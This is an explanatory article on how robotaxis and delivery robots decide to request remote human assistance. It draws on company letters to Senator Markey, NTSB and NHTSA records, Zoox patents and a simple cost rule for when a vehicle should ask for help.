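# How robotaxis and delivery robots decide to call remote assistance

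## What remote assistance is and who can start it

Remote assistance is help that a person in an operations centre gives, over a wireless link, to a vehicle that drives itself. The vehicle may be a robotaxi carrying passengers, a driverless truck, or a sidewalk delivery robot the size of a large cooler. Software steers and brakes, but occasionally the vehicle meets a situation the software cannot resolve, such as a lane full of traffic cones. It then sends a message to a person, who looks at the camera images and sends back advice, and the software continues driving. Companies openly describe this arrangement in general terms but don't disclose the details, especially the exact conditions that make a vehicle send the message.

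### The companies

In February and March 2026, seven US companies described their remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts. One was Aurora, which runs driverless trucks (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo, a unit of Google's parent Alphabet, has the largest robotaxi fleet. It had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to its blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), and 4,488 by November, when it recalled all of them (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). That month it also suspended its freeway rides after California barred its cars from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*), but it still carries passengers on city streets. Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs robotaxis under a federal exemption. Tesla has offered rides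 in Austin since June 2025. May Mobility, of Ann Arbor, works with transit agencies and ride-hailing firms. Motional keeps its remote staff in Las Vegas, and its cars typically still have a person aboard to supervise, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office based on the letters. Nuro, which won California's first deployment permit in 2020, now offers its driving software to carmakers and ride services. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, no longer operates. GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi work and fold the technical team into its driver-assistance programme, fourteen months after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The best-known sidewalk robot companies are Starship Technologies, Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, none of which received a letter from Markey.

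### Driving, stopping and helping

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. Its central term, the dynamic driving task, means the moment-to-moment work of driving. This consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and recognising what is on it, responding, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can do this whole task on a sustained basis, even if only under set conditions, such as in one part of a city or in fair weather.

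J3016 sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5, and driverless taxis are Level 4. At that level, the automated driving system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. This is a stable, stopped state for when the vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. The vehicle may park on the shoulder or stop in its lane, depending on what has failed and where.

A Level 3 car can rely on a person to take over the driving at a few seconds' notice, but a Level 4 vehicle may not. SAE International therefore defines remote assistance as "event-driven" information or advice that a distant human gives to keep a trip going when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS does all the driving throughout. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that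 it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person steers, brakes, accelerates or shifts gear in real time, and can overrule the ADS.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme affiliated with SAE, built on these definitions in a best practice on remote assistance, AVSC (2023). It added the term "trigger" for the condition that causes a vehicle to send a request. DGITM (2024), a paper from the French government's transport directorate, summarises the best practice and notes that developers set the triggers in advance, as thresholds or as types of situation. A robotaxi's "decision" to call for help is therefore in good part one that engineers made months earlier.

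The definitions no longer match practice in two places. The first is the phrase about situations the ADS "cannot manage". Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its vehicles also send requests when the ADS could confidently proceed without an answer. The AVSC's director, Darcyne Foldenauer, described a similar case in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Temporary lane markings lead onto the shoulder, and the vehicle has determined that it should follow them, but it asks a human to confirm before it does something the road rules normally forbid. A request like this, where the vehicle already has a plan, is a confirmation check and should not be counted as a failure.

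Companies also differ on whether remote staff may drive the vehicles. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff do not. Tesla told him that, as a last resort, its staff may take direct control of a car that is stationary or nearly so and move it at up to 10 mph. This is remote driving by SAE's definition, though Tesla classifies it as remote assistance. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving, which lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. The company said it had never used the tool outside training.

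Vehicle operators helped write these definitions. AutoVision News (2023) listed Aurora, Cruise, Motional, Waymo and Zoox among the AVSC's core members, and Aurora told Markey that it had led the effort. SAE Update (2024) reported that members must agree unanimously before the consortium publishes anything. Any of these companies could therefore have blocked a definition it disliked. Waymo cites a 2025 audit by the certification firm TÜV SÜD, which confirmed that its practices follow the AVSC document, but the auditor was applying criteria that Waymo had helped to write. Industry authorship does not make the definitions bad, and Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who writes about the safety of these vehicles, called the document useful and timely.

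### Four ways a session can start

The companies mostly describe sessions that the vehicle starts. Aurora's specialists respond to triggers from a truck. A Motional car that encounters unusual traffic controls at a pickup point comes to a safe stop and sends its remote centre a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The quality of this arrangement depends on how well the software detects its own difficulties.

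A rider can also start a session. Tesla is the most explicit about this. Its staff connect when the ADS or a rider requests help, and a rider's request opens a two-way audio line. Whether such a call counts as remote assistance depends on the definition. The AVSC calls it customer support and keeps it separate. Britain's standards body says in BSI (2023) that remote assistance can include support and information for people in the vehicle and for other road users. Australia's National Transport Commission classifies the same service under remote monitoring. A company could therefore leave all passenger calls out of its reported "remote assistance sessions" without being dishonest.

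People outside the vehicle can also prompt remote assistance, such as a police officer who wants it out of an intersection, a firefighter, or a driver whose way it blocks. They can't reach the software directly, so they contact a person at the company, who may or may not act on the vehicle. The French paper argues that the operator who then instructs the vehicle is intervening remotely, but the officer who calls is not.

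Last, staff monitoring the fleet may notice a problem that neither the vehicle nor anyone near it has reported. DGITM lists this as an ordinary case, in which the remote operator "considers that the system needs his intervention", and allows for it both after a stop and while the vehicle is moving. ISO (2025), an international standard for slow automated vehicles on fixed routes, also treats remote monitoring as a separate function from assistance and driving. The American companies are less clear. May Mobility's letter to Markey referred to the rate at which its team "initiates sessions", which may mean that staff step in unasked or may just be loose wording. Nuro mentioned assistants who "supervise vehicles" and, elsewhere in the same letter, said they help when the vehicle encounters uncertainty.

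None of the seven letters gives the share of sessions that begin in each of the four ways. Those shares would be useful because each way of starting a session indicates something different about the vehicle. Koopman argued in AutoVision News that frequent calls for help are a problem of cost, not safety. The danger, in his view, is a vehicle that should have called but did not, and "is driving confused without realizing it". Only a rider, a bystander or a watching employee can then start a session. A call from one of them does not prove that the vehicle missed a problem, since riders also call about lost keys, but a company looking for its vehicles' blind spots would check those calls first.

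### Who is watching

Waymo told Markey that its agents are "not passively monitoring" vehicles to spot when they should step in. They wait in a common pool, answer a request from whichever vehicle sends one, and then return to the pool. SAE International uses a telephone to illustrate the difference between monitoring and being receptive. A person who hears a telephone ring was receptive to it, but was not necessarily monitoring it. Being receptive takes less work and carries less responsibility.

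The staffing figures support the claim. Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for its 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Each agent's actual load is lower because some vehicles will be parked or charging, but no one could watch even a dozen streets at once closely enough to prevent a crash.

Waymo probably has a second reason for the firm wording, though it doesn't say so. BSI counts a person as driving remotely if they watch the road from afar so that they can make an immediate, safety-critical intervention, even if they never touch a control. If a company described its agents as monitors, people would be more likely to call them drivers and to ask after each collision why they had not stepped in.

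Zoox does say in its letter that its remote staff, whom it calls tacticians, monitor the robotaxis in its fleet, but that they are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request. By their own accounts, both Waymo and Zoox guide a vehicle only after it asks for help. They differ in whether anybody might see trouble before then, but Zoox gives little detail about this. Monitoring could mean watching live video from every car or a map with coloured dots. Zoox also doesn't explain what a tactician should do on seeing a car in difficulty that has sent no request. Tesla's approach is closer to Waymo's. Its operators watch a queue of help requests, not the cars, and cannot connect to a vehicle at will; internal software assigns them.

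### What the public record consists of

The letters to Markey are the fullest source on all seven companies, and the most carefully worded. An executive who signs a letter to a senator is unlikely to state a plain falsehood about where staff sit or whether they can steer the vehicles, so the letters deserve a fair amount of trust on matters of design. They are weaker on performance, because much of the text describes what a system "is designed to" do. The companies also chose which questions to answer. None would publish how often its vehicles send requests, and Tesla's numbered replies skip the questions on frequency, delay, past incidents and internal policies. When asked about crashes or near misses in which remote assistance had played a part, Motional said it had had none. Aurora did not answer that question and said instead that its specialists only give advice.

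Markey's staff asked for more and obtained some figures on transmission delay that are not in the letters. Their report is written from a critic's point of view, but it cites one useful piece of evidence against the companies' assurances that the ADS will ignore bad advice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

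Company blogs add explanation and videos but little independent support. Waymo published its post on the same day as its letter, with the same figures and the same anecdote about flying naval jets, so the two count as one source. Patents need even more caution, because a company may never have used its patented method on a street.

Recall filings are better evidence of what went wrong, because a manufacturer that misleads the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about a defect risks penalties. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two recalls that Waymo filed in November 2026. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving, and the other concerned officers directing traffic by hand. A filing is much weaker evidence that the repair works than that the defect exists. The same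 article reports that NHTSA was looking again at Waymo's earlier software fix to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix.

Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo and Zoox both say they do not ask the agency to keep their crash narratives confidential. These reports are numerous but brief, and they need not include a robotaxi that blocks a street for an hour without touching anything. The NTSB investigates few crashes, but it does so in much more depth and with access to company records.

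Press accounts are often the only public record of an event without a collision. They are reliable on the time, the place and what a camera caught, but they rarely show what the vehicle's system was doing. On November 6, 2026, as Kelety reported, a widely shared video showed a Waymo car trying to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Only Waymo's logs would show whether the car had requested remote assistance first, and the public cannot see them.

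## How the vehicle asks and what it does with the answer

Waymo's 2024 explainer, *Fleet response*, illustrates an ordinary request with a robotaxi whose software cannot tell which lane road workers have closed because the traffic cones are in an odd pattern. The car asks a remote agent which lane is closed, the agent answers, and the car plans its own way past the cones. The exchange usually takes seconds. The car has to behave sensibly while it waits, and its software then has to decide whether to act on the answer.

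### One request, step by step

A request's type determines which agents may answer it. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that it trains and tests agents separately for each type, and that an agent's account gives access only to the tools the agent has passed the test for. A question about traffic cones therefore goes to an available agent certified to answer it.

The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has recognised around the car. The agent can also rewind the video, which helps when a truck now hides a sign that was in view ten seconds earlier. Zoox's staff also get sound and can see the ADS's next planned action. Motional shows its agents only the view outside the car, with no picture or sound from the cabin.

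Meanwhile the ADS stays in control, and what it does depends on the question. Waymo told Markey that its cars keep making decisions from what they can sense and resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent has answered, though it gave no figure. In the cones example, an arrow board or the path of the car ahead may resolve the question as the car gets closer. Many requests are in effect precautions, which the car sends early in case it still needs help when it gets there.

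Waymo's cars keep driving during some requests for help but wait for an answer during others. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they may go, then wait for the answer. The wait is normally short, but during a San Francisco power failure in December 2025, so many cars asked at once that some stood at intersections. Waymo has not published a list of the requests that make a car wait. Motional's cars behave more uniformly, typically stopping or slowing to a crawl before a human gets involved.

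When the answer arrives, the ADS checks it against the current scene. In a video Waymo pointed Markey to, a car receives a suggested route but waits because a cyclist is about to enter that route. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the agent proposes merging again, and the car merges. May Mobility told Markey that its software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and that it blocks expired commands. Blocking them is sensible in moving traffic because a gap that was open five seconds ago may have closed.

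If nothing gets the car moving, a person has to go to it. Waymo sends its roadside crew to retrieve the car by hand. Motional's car stays in its minimal risk condition until field staff reach it.

### What the human may send back

For Waymo's simplest requests, an agent checks whether anyone is in the car or whether the last rider left a mess. Questions about traffic are harder. The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* quotes a company statement that requests are often multiple-choice questions. An agent can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, propose a path for it to consider. One illustration in *Fleet response* shows a Waymo car in a truck's way on a narrow, blocked street. An agent guides the car to make room by using a private driveway, which Waymo's cars do not normally cross.

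The companies differ mainly in how they split the planning between the software and the human. If the human only answers a question about cones, the software updates one fact in its picture of the road and still does all the planning, whereas a human who proposes a path does much of the planning.

At Motional and May Mobility, the vehicle usually proposes the plan. According to Motional's *Smart Choices*, a stopped car has already worked out several ways forward and asks an agent to double-check them. It may have stopped because something blocks a sensor, or because the only way forward crosses a lane divider, which its programming forbids. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a jammed pickup area. May Mobility's staff approve or suggest choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", which the company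 doesn't let the software do on its own.

This keeps the human's task small, which is probably why companies like it. But a hurried person can approve a plausible plan without much thought, and neither company has published how often its agents reject one. When Motional wrote its letter in March 2026, its Las Vegas cars also still had a person behind the wheel, who could have caught a bad plan that an agent had approved. Motional didn't start matching Uber customers with cars that have nobody behind the wheel until December, as The Straits Times reported in *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*.

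Zoox gives its staff a more open task. They may assess the scene for the ADS or suggest a path for the robotaxi to follow, and the ADS then decides whether and how to use their input. Nuro mentioned only "limited, structured input" and gave no example.

Aurora's answer to Markey is most informative about what happens when nobody responds. Its trucks use freeways, where a truck waiting in its lane for advice is a hazard. Interiano, the executive who signed the letter, wrote that Aurora had set a safety requirement that a truck's safety should not suffer if nobody responds to its trigger, for whatever reason. The truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. This is a stronger commitment than a promise of fast answers because it also covers a failed connection or an absent operator. However, it assumes that the truck can find a place to pull off and has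 recognised its difficulty early enough to get there.

### Moving the car by hand

Tesla gives its remote staff more power than any of the other six companies does. They can advise the ADS, change the car's path, and send single commands to nudge the car a short way forward or back, lock or unlock the doors, restart a system, or change the destination. If all that fails, an operator may drive the car at up to 10 mph. Tesla wrote in one part of its letter that an operator can take over only at 2 mph or less, and in another that direct input begins only "from a stationary position", so the exact rule is uncertain. The software checks the connection quality and the car's condition before it accepts a command.

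These limits have not prevented collisions. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* cites a count by the news site Electrek, based on Tesla's reports to NHTSA. In July 2025 a car in Austin would not move on, and a remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator drove a car into a construction barrier at 9 mph. In the other three collisions, later in 2026, cars hit a tree stump in Houston and, at walking pace or less, a parked SUV and a dumpster.

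Five collisions are weak evidence of how often remote takeovers end in a crash, because Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take over, and they do so in tight places where any driver might scrape something. The two fastest collisions are still awkward for Tesla because both happened before it wrote to Markey in March 2026, and its letter skipped his question about crashes in which remote staff had played a part.

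Waymo's nearest equivalent is a tool for moving a car off a fast road at 2 mph, which as of February 2026 Waymo had used only in training. The difference in speed matters because a car at 10 mph has 25 times the kinetic energy it has at 2 mph. Still, Tesla has a fair reason for having the capability, since a car that nobody can move remotely must stay where it is until a first responder or a company employee arrives.

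### Transmission delay and answer time

Public debate about remote assistance confuses latency with answer time. Latency, or transmission delay, is the time a message takes to cross the network. Answer time runs from when the car sends a request to when it receives a reply, including the seconds a person spends looking at the scene and thinking. The companies have disclosed much more about latency than about answer time. The table combines the figures in their letters with those that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey obtained by asking again.

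| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | no figure |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms (median) | no figure |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | no figure |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | no figure |
| Zoox | no figure | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | no figure | no figure |

Motional's lopsided numbers make sense if the car sends video and the agent sends back a short instruction.

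Waymo and Markey's office disagree about how much distance affects these figures. Waymo told the senator that the route through the network matters far more than miles, and that its US centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own overseas figure is two-thirds higher than its domestic one. Both statements are correct, but the dispute matters less than either side suggests, because an extra 100 milliseconds each way adds a fifth of a second to an exchange that already takes several seconds.

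Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no comparable threshold for remote assistance. Tesla, the only company whose staff sometimes drive vehicles remotely, gave no delay figure.

Only Waymo said anything about how long answers take. It told Markey that the average is "a matter of seconds", including transmission in both directions and the agent's thinking time. Markey had also asked for the worst case, which Waymo did not give, and an average of a few seconds is compatible with some very long waits. In its blog post *Advice, not control*, Waymo compared the speed of its connection to the blink of an eye. The comparison is accurate for the network but could easily mislead readers about how soon a car gets its answer.

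### After a collision

Unlike most requests, a collision alert is sent when the event is already over. Waymo told Markey that it designed these alerts to reach an operator in about 100 milliseconds, so that a person can confirm that a collision took place. It said the car should pull over whether or not anyone confirms. Its Event Response Team, which works only in the United States, then deals with the police, the rider and the tow truck.

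In one case, on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph when she crossed quickly from between two stopped vehicles. The car braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped in its lane almost at once. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb further up the street, where it stayed until the police came.

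The agent had no part in the braking and could not have had one. At 17 mph a car covers about 25 feet a second, so it would have traveled 7 or 8 feet in the time it took to send a picture to Michigan and a command back, even if nobody needed time to react. Waymo says it did not design remote assistance for avoiding collisions. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), an Education Week article, reports Waymo's claim that the car slowed to under 6 mph before it touched the girl. The NTSB has confirmed that the car braked but has not published an impact speed.

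After the impact, the car stood in the lane and later moved on an agent's directions, whereas Waymo's letter describes a car that pulls over by itself. Staying still may well be better, because a car that has just hit someone should not move until somebody knows where that person is. The NTSB has not said how long the car stood there, or whether it requested directions or an agent gave them without a request. NHTSA is investigating the response after the impact as well as the car's behaviour near the school.

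### When the answer is wrong

All seven companies assured Markey, in varying terms, that their vehicles will not follow dangerous advice. Zoox made the strongest promise, saying its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said its automated driving system can reject any guidance it classifies as unsafe, and that the company tests this ability with every software release. None of the seven has published how often its vehicles reject guidance.

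An empty Waymo car failed the best public test of the claim in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

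The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before an agent in Novi replied "No", a fourth car passed the bus. The Waymo car then set off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB's preliminary account gives no reason for the agent's mistake. Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or had seen an old picture because of a slow connection. Both explanations are unlikely because the agent was in the US. Waymo's staff with foreign licences work overseas, and its American centres have the faster connection. Even a picture a second or two old should have shown the stop arms.

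The wording of the question may have contributed. The question had two parts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so it is unclear which part the agent was denying by answering "No." Waymo also told Markey that it measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them some reason to be quick.

The car probably accepted the answer because it had little evidence to check it against. The companies' assurances don't distinguish between answers like this and proposed paths. When an agent proposes a path, the car has good independent evidence about whether the path is clear. Its sensors can detect a cyclist or a parked van whatever the agent believes, and Waymo's video of the waiting car shows such a check. But when the car asks whether a bus has active signals, it is usually asking because its own evidence has not settled the matter.

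As an invented example, suppose the software estimates a 60% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active falls to about 3%, and the car would have good reason to go. If the software had started at 99%, the same "No" would leave the chance at about 67%, and the car should stay put. No company has disclosed how its software weighs an answer, or whether it uses probabilities in this way.

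The example also shows that the car doesn't have to rely entirely on one agent's answer. Even a 3% chance of driving past children boarding a bus is high when the car could wait another half-minute instead. A company could require a second agent to agree before a car passes a vehicle it has stopped for and identified as a school bus. It could also let one agent keep the car stopped but require more evidence before the car proceeds. Such rules are best suited to confirmation checks, because the car presumably has some evidence for its plan already. The public record doesn't show whether the Austin question was a confirmation check, or the software's confidence level when it sent the question.

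Even if the car had never asked, it might still have behaved incorrectly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers earlier school bus passings, describes Waymo cars that stopped for a bus and then moved off too soon. The January case shows that a wrong answer to a question of fact can send a stopped car past a loading school bus, even though the companies' assurances made no exception for such answers. It doesn't show that cars will follow a proposed path into an obstacle, so it supports a narrower conclusion than the doubt Markey's office drew from it.

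An agent's proposed path may be safer than a one-word answer because the car can check the path, even though proposing a path seems more intrusive.

### Whether the person who answers is driving

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee on February 4, 2026 that the company's remote staff "provide guidance" and do not drive, that their input is one among several, and that the vehicle is always in charge of the driving task. Philip Koopman disputed these statements the next day in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argued that a vehicle can be "in charge" of a task while a human performs part of it. For example, an agent who tells the vehicle the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving that the software could not do. In response to the claim that remote staff provide only one input among several, he pointed out that the accelerator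 pedal in a modern car is also only one input to a computer.

Koopman argues that deciding whether it is all right to pass a stopped school bus is part of driving, wherever the person sits. He is not claiming that anyone in the Philippines has a steering wheel, and he said in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, a later post with the journalist Junko Yoshida, that he doesn't expect anyone there to have one. He illustrates the argument with an imaginary shuttle that follows a fixed line along the road, so the only driving is stopping and going at traffic lights (Koopman, *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*). If a remote person tells the shuttle that the light is green, very little driving remains for the machine to do.

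Koopman had asked for a written denial, and Waymo's letter of February 17 comes close to one, though it doesn't name him. Waymo said that the ADS performs the whole driving task throughout, and that the agent supplies "a piece of data or advice" that the ADS may use or reject. It also said that it has no remote drivers and no staff who could start driving a car remotely. Andrew Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, sided with Waymo the same day in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (2026). He complained that people were treating Peña's testimony as a "gotcha" and argued that the partnership between humans and automated vehicles should be discussed as something normal.

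Both sides rely on the SAE standard, which does not settle the matter. It counts recognising what is on the road as part of the driving task, which favours Koopman, but its empty-bag example treats the same act by a remote person as assistance, which favours Waymo. Under the definitions as written, Waymo can fairly say that its agents assist. Its case is weaker when it uses the word to suggest that their answers are never decisive, because in Austin a stopped car drove on after a one-word answer from an agent in Michigan.

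Koopman also proposed that a Waymo car drops to Level 2 for "a few tens of seconds" whenever it asks for help. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. This proposal is less convincing, because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road continuously and be ready to brake, and an agent answering a multiple-choice question on a screen can do neither.

Koopman makes a better proposal in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, where he replaces the choice between "assistant" and "driver" with six human roles: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. Under that scheme, the Austin agent was a decision-maker and the Santa Monica agent was mostly a responder. A regulator could set separate requirements for each role without first agreeing on who was driving.

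The label still matters for liability. Yoshida writes in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* that the law is unclear about who is liable for a crash that follows wrong advice. The candidates include the company, the agent and, in Waymo's case, the contractor that employs the agent overseas.

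## When asking is worth the wait

When a vehicle asks for help, it may have to wait, and the answer may be wrong, as it was in Austin. Acting alone avoids both problems, but the vehicle may make a mistake of its own. A simple formula can compare the two choices, although no robotaxi company has disclosed whether its software uses one.

### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that the vehicle makes an error if it acts alone, and e the chance that it makes one because the human answered wrongly. Let C be the cost of an error and w the cost of waiting. Acting alone then costs pC on average. Asking costs w + eC, because the vehicle pays for the wait every time and still sometimes goes wrong. Asking pays when

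pC > w + eC

Suppose, for illustration, that C = 1,000, w = 8 and p = 0.02. The expected loss from acting alone is 20. If e = 0.005, the expected loss from asking is 8 + 5 = 13, so the vehicle should ask. If the road and the software stay the same but the human is less reliable, with e = 0.015, the expected loss from asking rises to 8 + 15 = 23, so the vehicle should act alone.

Dividing by C shows that the vehicle should ask when p is greater than e + w/C. In the example, this threshold is 1.3% with the better agent and 2.3% with the worse one. It is never below e, even if w is zero. If a company has its vehicles ask when p is below e, it pays for advice that makes them less safe.

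When an error would be very serious, the wait hardly affects whether the car should ask. With C = 100,000, the same wait adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the threshold. A car facing a loading school bus should therefore ask whenever the human is more likely than the software to be right, almost regardless of how long the answer takes.

The relevant e is the agents' error rate on the requests that vehicles actually send, many of which involve confusing scenes. Glare that obscures a scene for the software may also obscure it for a person looking at the same camera image. Agents could therefore do well on routine questions and still have a high e on these requests. Waymo could presumably estimate both e and w from its agents' performance scores, but it has published neither.

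Adding a second agent can make asking worthwhile again. Suppose the worse agent's answer takes effect only if a colleague agrees, and that this doubles the wait to 16. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about once in 4,400 requests. The expected loss from asking, including the wait and the risk of error, is then a little over 16, which is below 20. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because both agents would see the same pictures.

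### Asking early and stopping badly

How long a request for help holds people up depends heavily on when the vehicle asks. At 25 mph a car covers about 37 feet a second, so a car that asks 300 feet before a row of cones has about eight seconds to get an answer before anyone has to wait. Cruise said its cars often asked before it was certain they would need help, which fits this reasoning.

Early requests also have drawbacks. The cameras show less from 300 feet away, and the scene may change before the car arrives. Some problems would have cleared up without help, and each unnecessary request takes up an agent whom another car may need.

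A bad stopping place raises w. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on what happens after driverless vehicles stop, finds that in many incidents first responders had to reach remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand. Such a wait delays an ambulance crew or the traffic behind, as well as the rider.

Suppose the penalty for waiting is 2 in a parking bay and 50 in a freeway lane, with e at 0.5% and C at 1,000. The threshold is then 0.7% in the bay and 5.5% in the lane, so a car that applied the rule literally would ask least readily where it was in most danger. The rule goes wrong here because it leaves out a third choice, which is to move somewhere safer and ask from there. Interiano described a similar manoeuvre as Aurora's fallback when nobody answers a truck. But a truck that has already stopped in its lane may no longer be able to move, which is another reason to ask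 early.

### Why a confident vehicle may still ask

Waymo's cars may ask for help even when they can confidently proceed, which the company's letter to Markey calls "a helpful safety redundancy." This makes sense if asking causes little delay. If a car keeps driving while it waits, w might be 1 instead of 8. With e at 0.5% and C at 1,000, the threshold falls from 1.3% to 0.6%. A car that is 99% sure of its plan is confident by most standards, but its 1% chance of error is above the lower threshold, so it should ask.

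The answer can also be useful after the trip. Motional says in its letter that plans reviewed by its agents can become training data, which should reduce the need for help later. The cost rule leaves out this benefit, so it understates the value of asking.

None of this proves that Waymo's cars request help for these reasons. The company has an interest in describing requests as a precaution rather than a sign of weakness, and it has not published the share of requests made when the car's software has high confidence.

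### Confidence thresholds in Zoox's patents

*Teleoperator Situational Awareness* (Lockwood, Gogna and colleagues, 2020), a patent granted to Zoox, describes a vehicle that calculates how likely it is to be operating correctly, which includes driving safely, legally and comfortably. The vehicle asks for help if this likelihood drops below a threshold or keeps falling for long enough. It can smooth the readings so that a single odd value doesn't trigger a request.

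In one of the patent's sample screens, the software is 100% confident that an object in the road is static, but the system's overall confidence is only 34%. Software can identify an object with high confidence and still be unable to determine how the vehicle should respond.

Other triggers in the same patent depend on where the vehicle is or what it is about to do. It may request help when it approaches a railway crossing or a school zone, when other vehicles have recently requested help nearby, or when it is evaluating a risky manoeuvre such as using the oncoming lane. These triggers fit the cost rule. A school zone raises C, so a smaller chance of error justifies a request. Recent requests nearby suggest a higher p before the vehicle's sensors have detected anything unusual.

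In this design, engineers can assign confidence levels in advance instead of having the software calculate a probability. For example, if the software detects several people, some traffic cones and a backhoe, it can label the scene a construction zone, a label to which the engineers have assigned low confidence. This is simpler than estimating p and may be more dependable, but it works only for situations the engineers thought of.

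*Collaborative Vehicle Path Generation* (Houshmand, Gogna and McClelland, 2022), a Zoox patent application, applies the threshold to a planned trajectory. In its example, a stopped vehicle, a toolbox and a fallen traffic cone block all three lanes of a road. The car's confidence in its best trajectory is too low, so it sends a request, and a remote operator chooses from several candidate trajectories. The car then gives that choice some weight when it searches for a path using fresh sensor data.

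The inventors want the car to do all this without stopping, possibly even at highway speed, which would reduce w in the cost rule. They note that other methods, such as having the operator draw a path, may force the car to slow down or stop.

Another application, *Interactions Between Vehicle And Teleoperations System* (Lockwood, 2022), describes a vehicle that reports when an event lowers its confidence in its path below a threshold. The remote system then determines how much guidance to give.

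Zoox has not disclosed whether its robotaxis use any of these designs, and the Zoox letter mentions no confidence score or threshold.

### Chow's option to reject

The cost rule is much older than robotaxis. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern recognition systems that can reject an item instead of classifying it. Rejecting more items reduces errors but leaves more items unclassified, and Chow derived the best tradeoff between the two. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, a later paper, states the rule in terms of cost: the system should reject an item when the expected cost of classifying it exceeds the cost of rejecting it.

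Chow's model uses a single penalty for rejection. Setting that penalty to w + eC gives the rule for vehicles. It helps to split the penalty in two because a company can shorten the wait and improve the answers independently.

Chow also showed that one can calculate a system's error rate from how its rejections change with the threshold. Suppose a company raises its threshold from 1% to 2%, and its vehicles then send 100 fewer requests in 10,000 scenes. In those 100 scenes, the estimated chance of error was between 1% and 2%, so the company should expect one or two extra errors. If the estimates are right, it can predict this before any errors occur.

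### When the estimate of p is wrong

The weakest part of the rule is the condition that the software's estimates be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time. If the software puts the chance of error at 2% in each of 1,000 scenes and the vehicle acts alone, there should be about 20 errors. Forty errors would mean the software was overconfident.

This check gets much harder when errors are rare. If the software estimates a one in 100,000 chance of error, a company needs several million comparable scenes to tell whether the true chance is twice that. Also, when a vehicle asks for help and follows a human's answer, nobody sees what it would have done alone. Waymo can partly work around this because its cars resolve most requests before an agent replies. It could compare the car's conclusion with the agent's and investigate disagreements, though it has not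 said whether it does.

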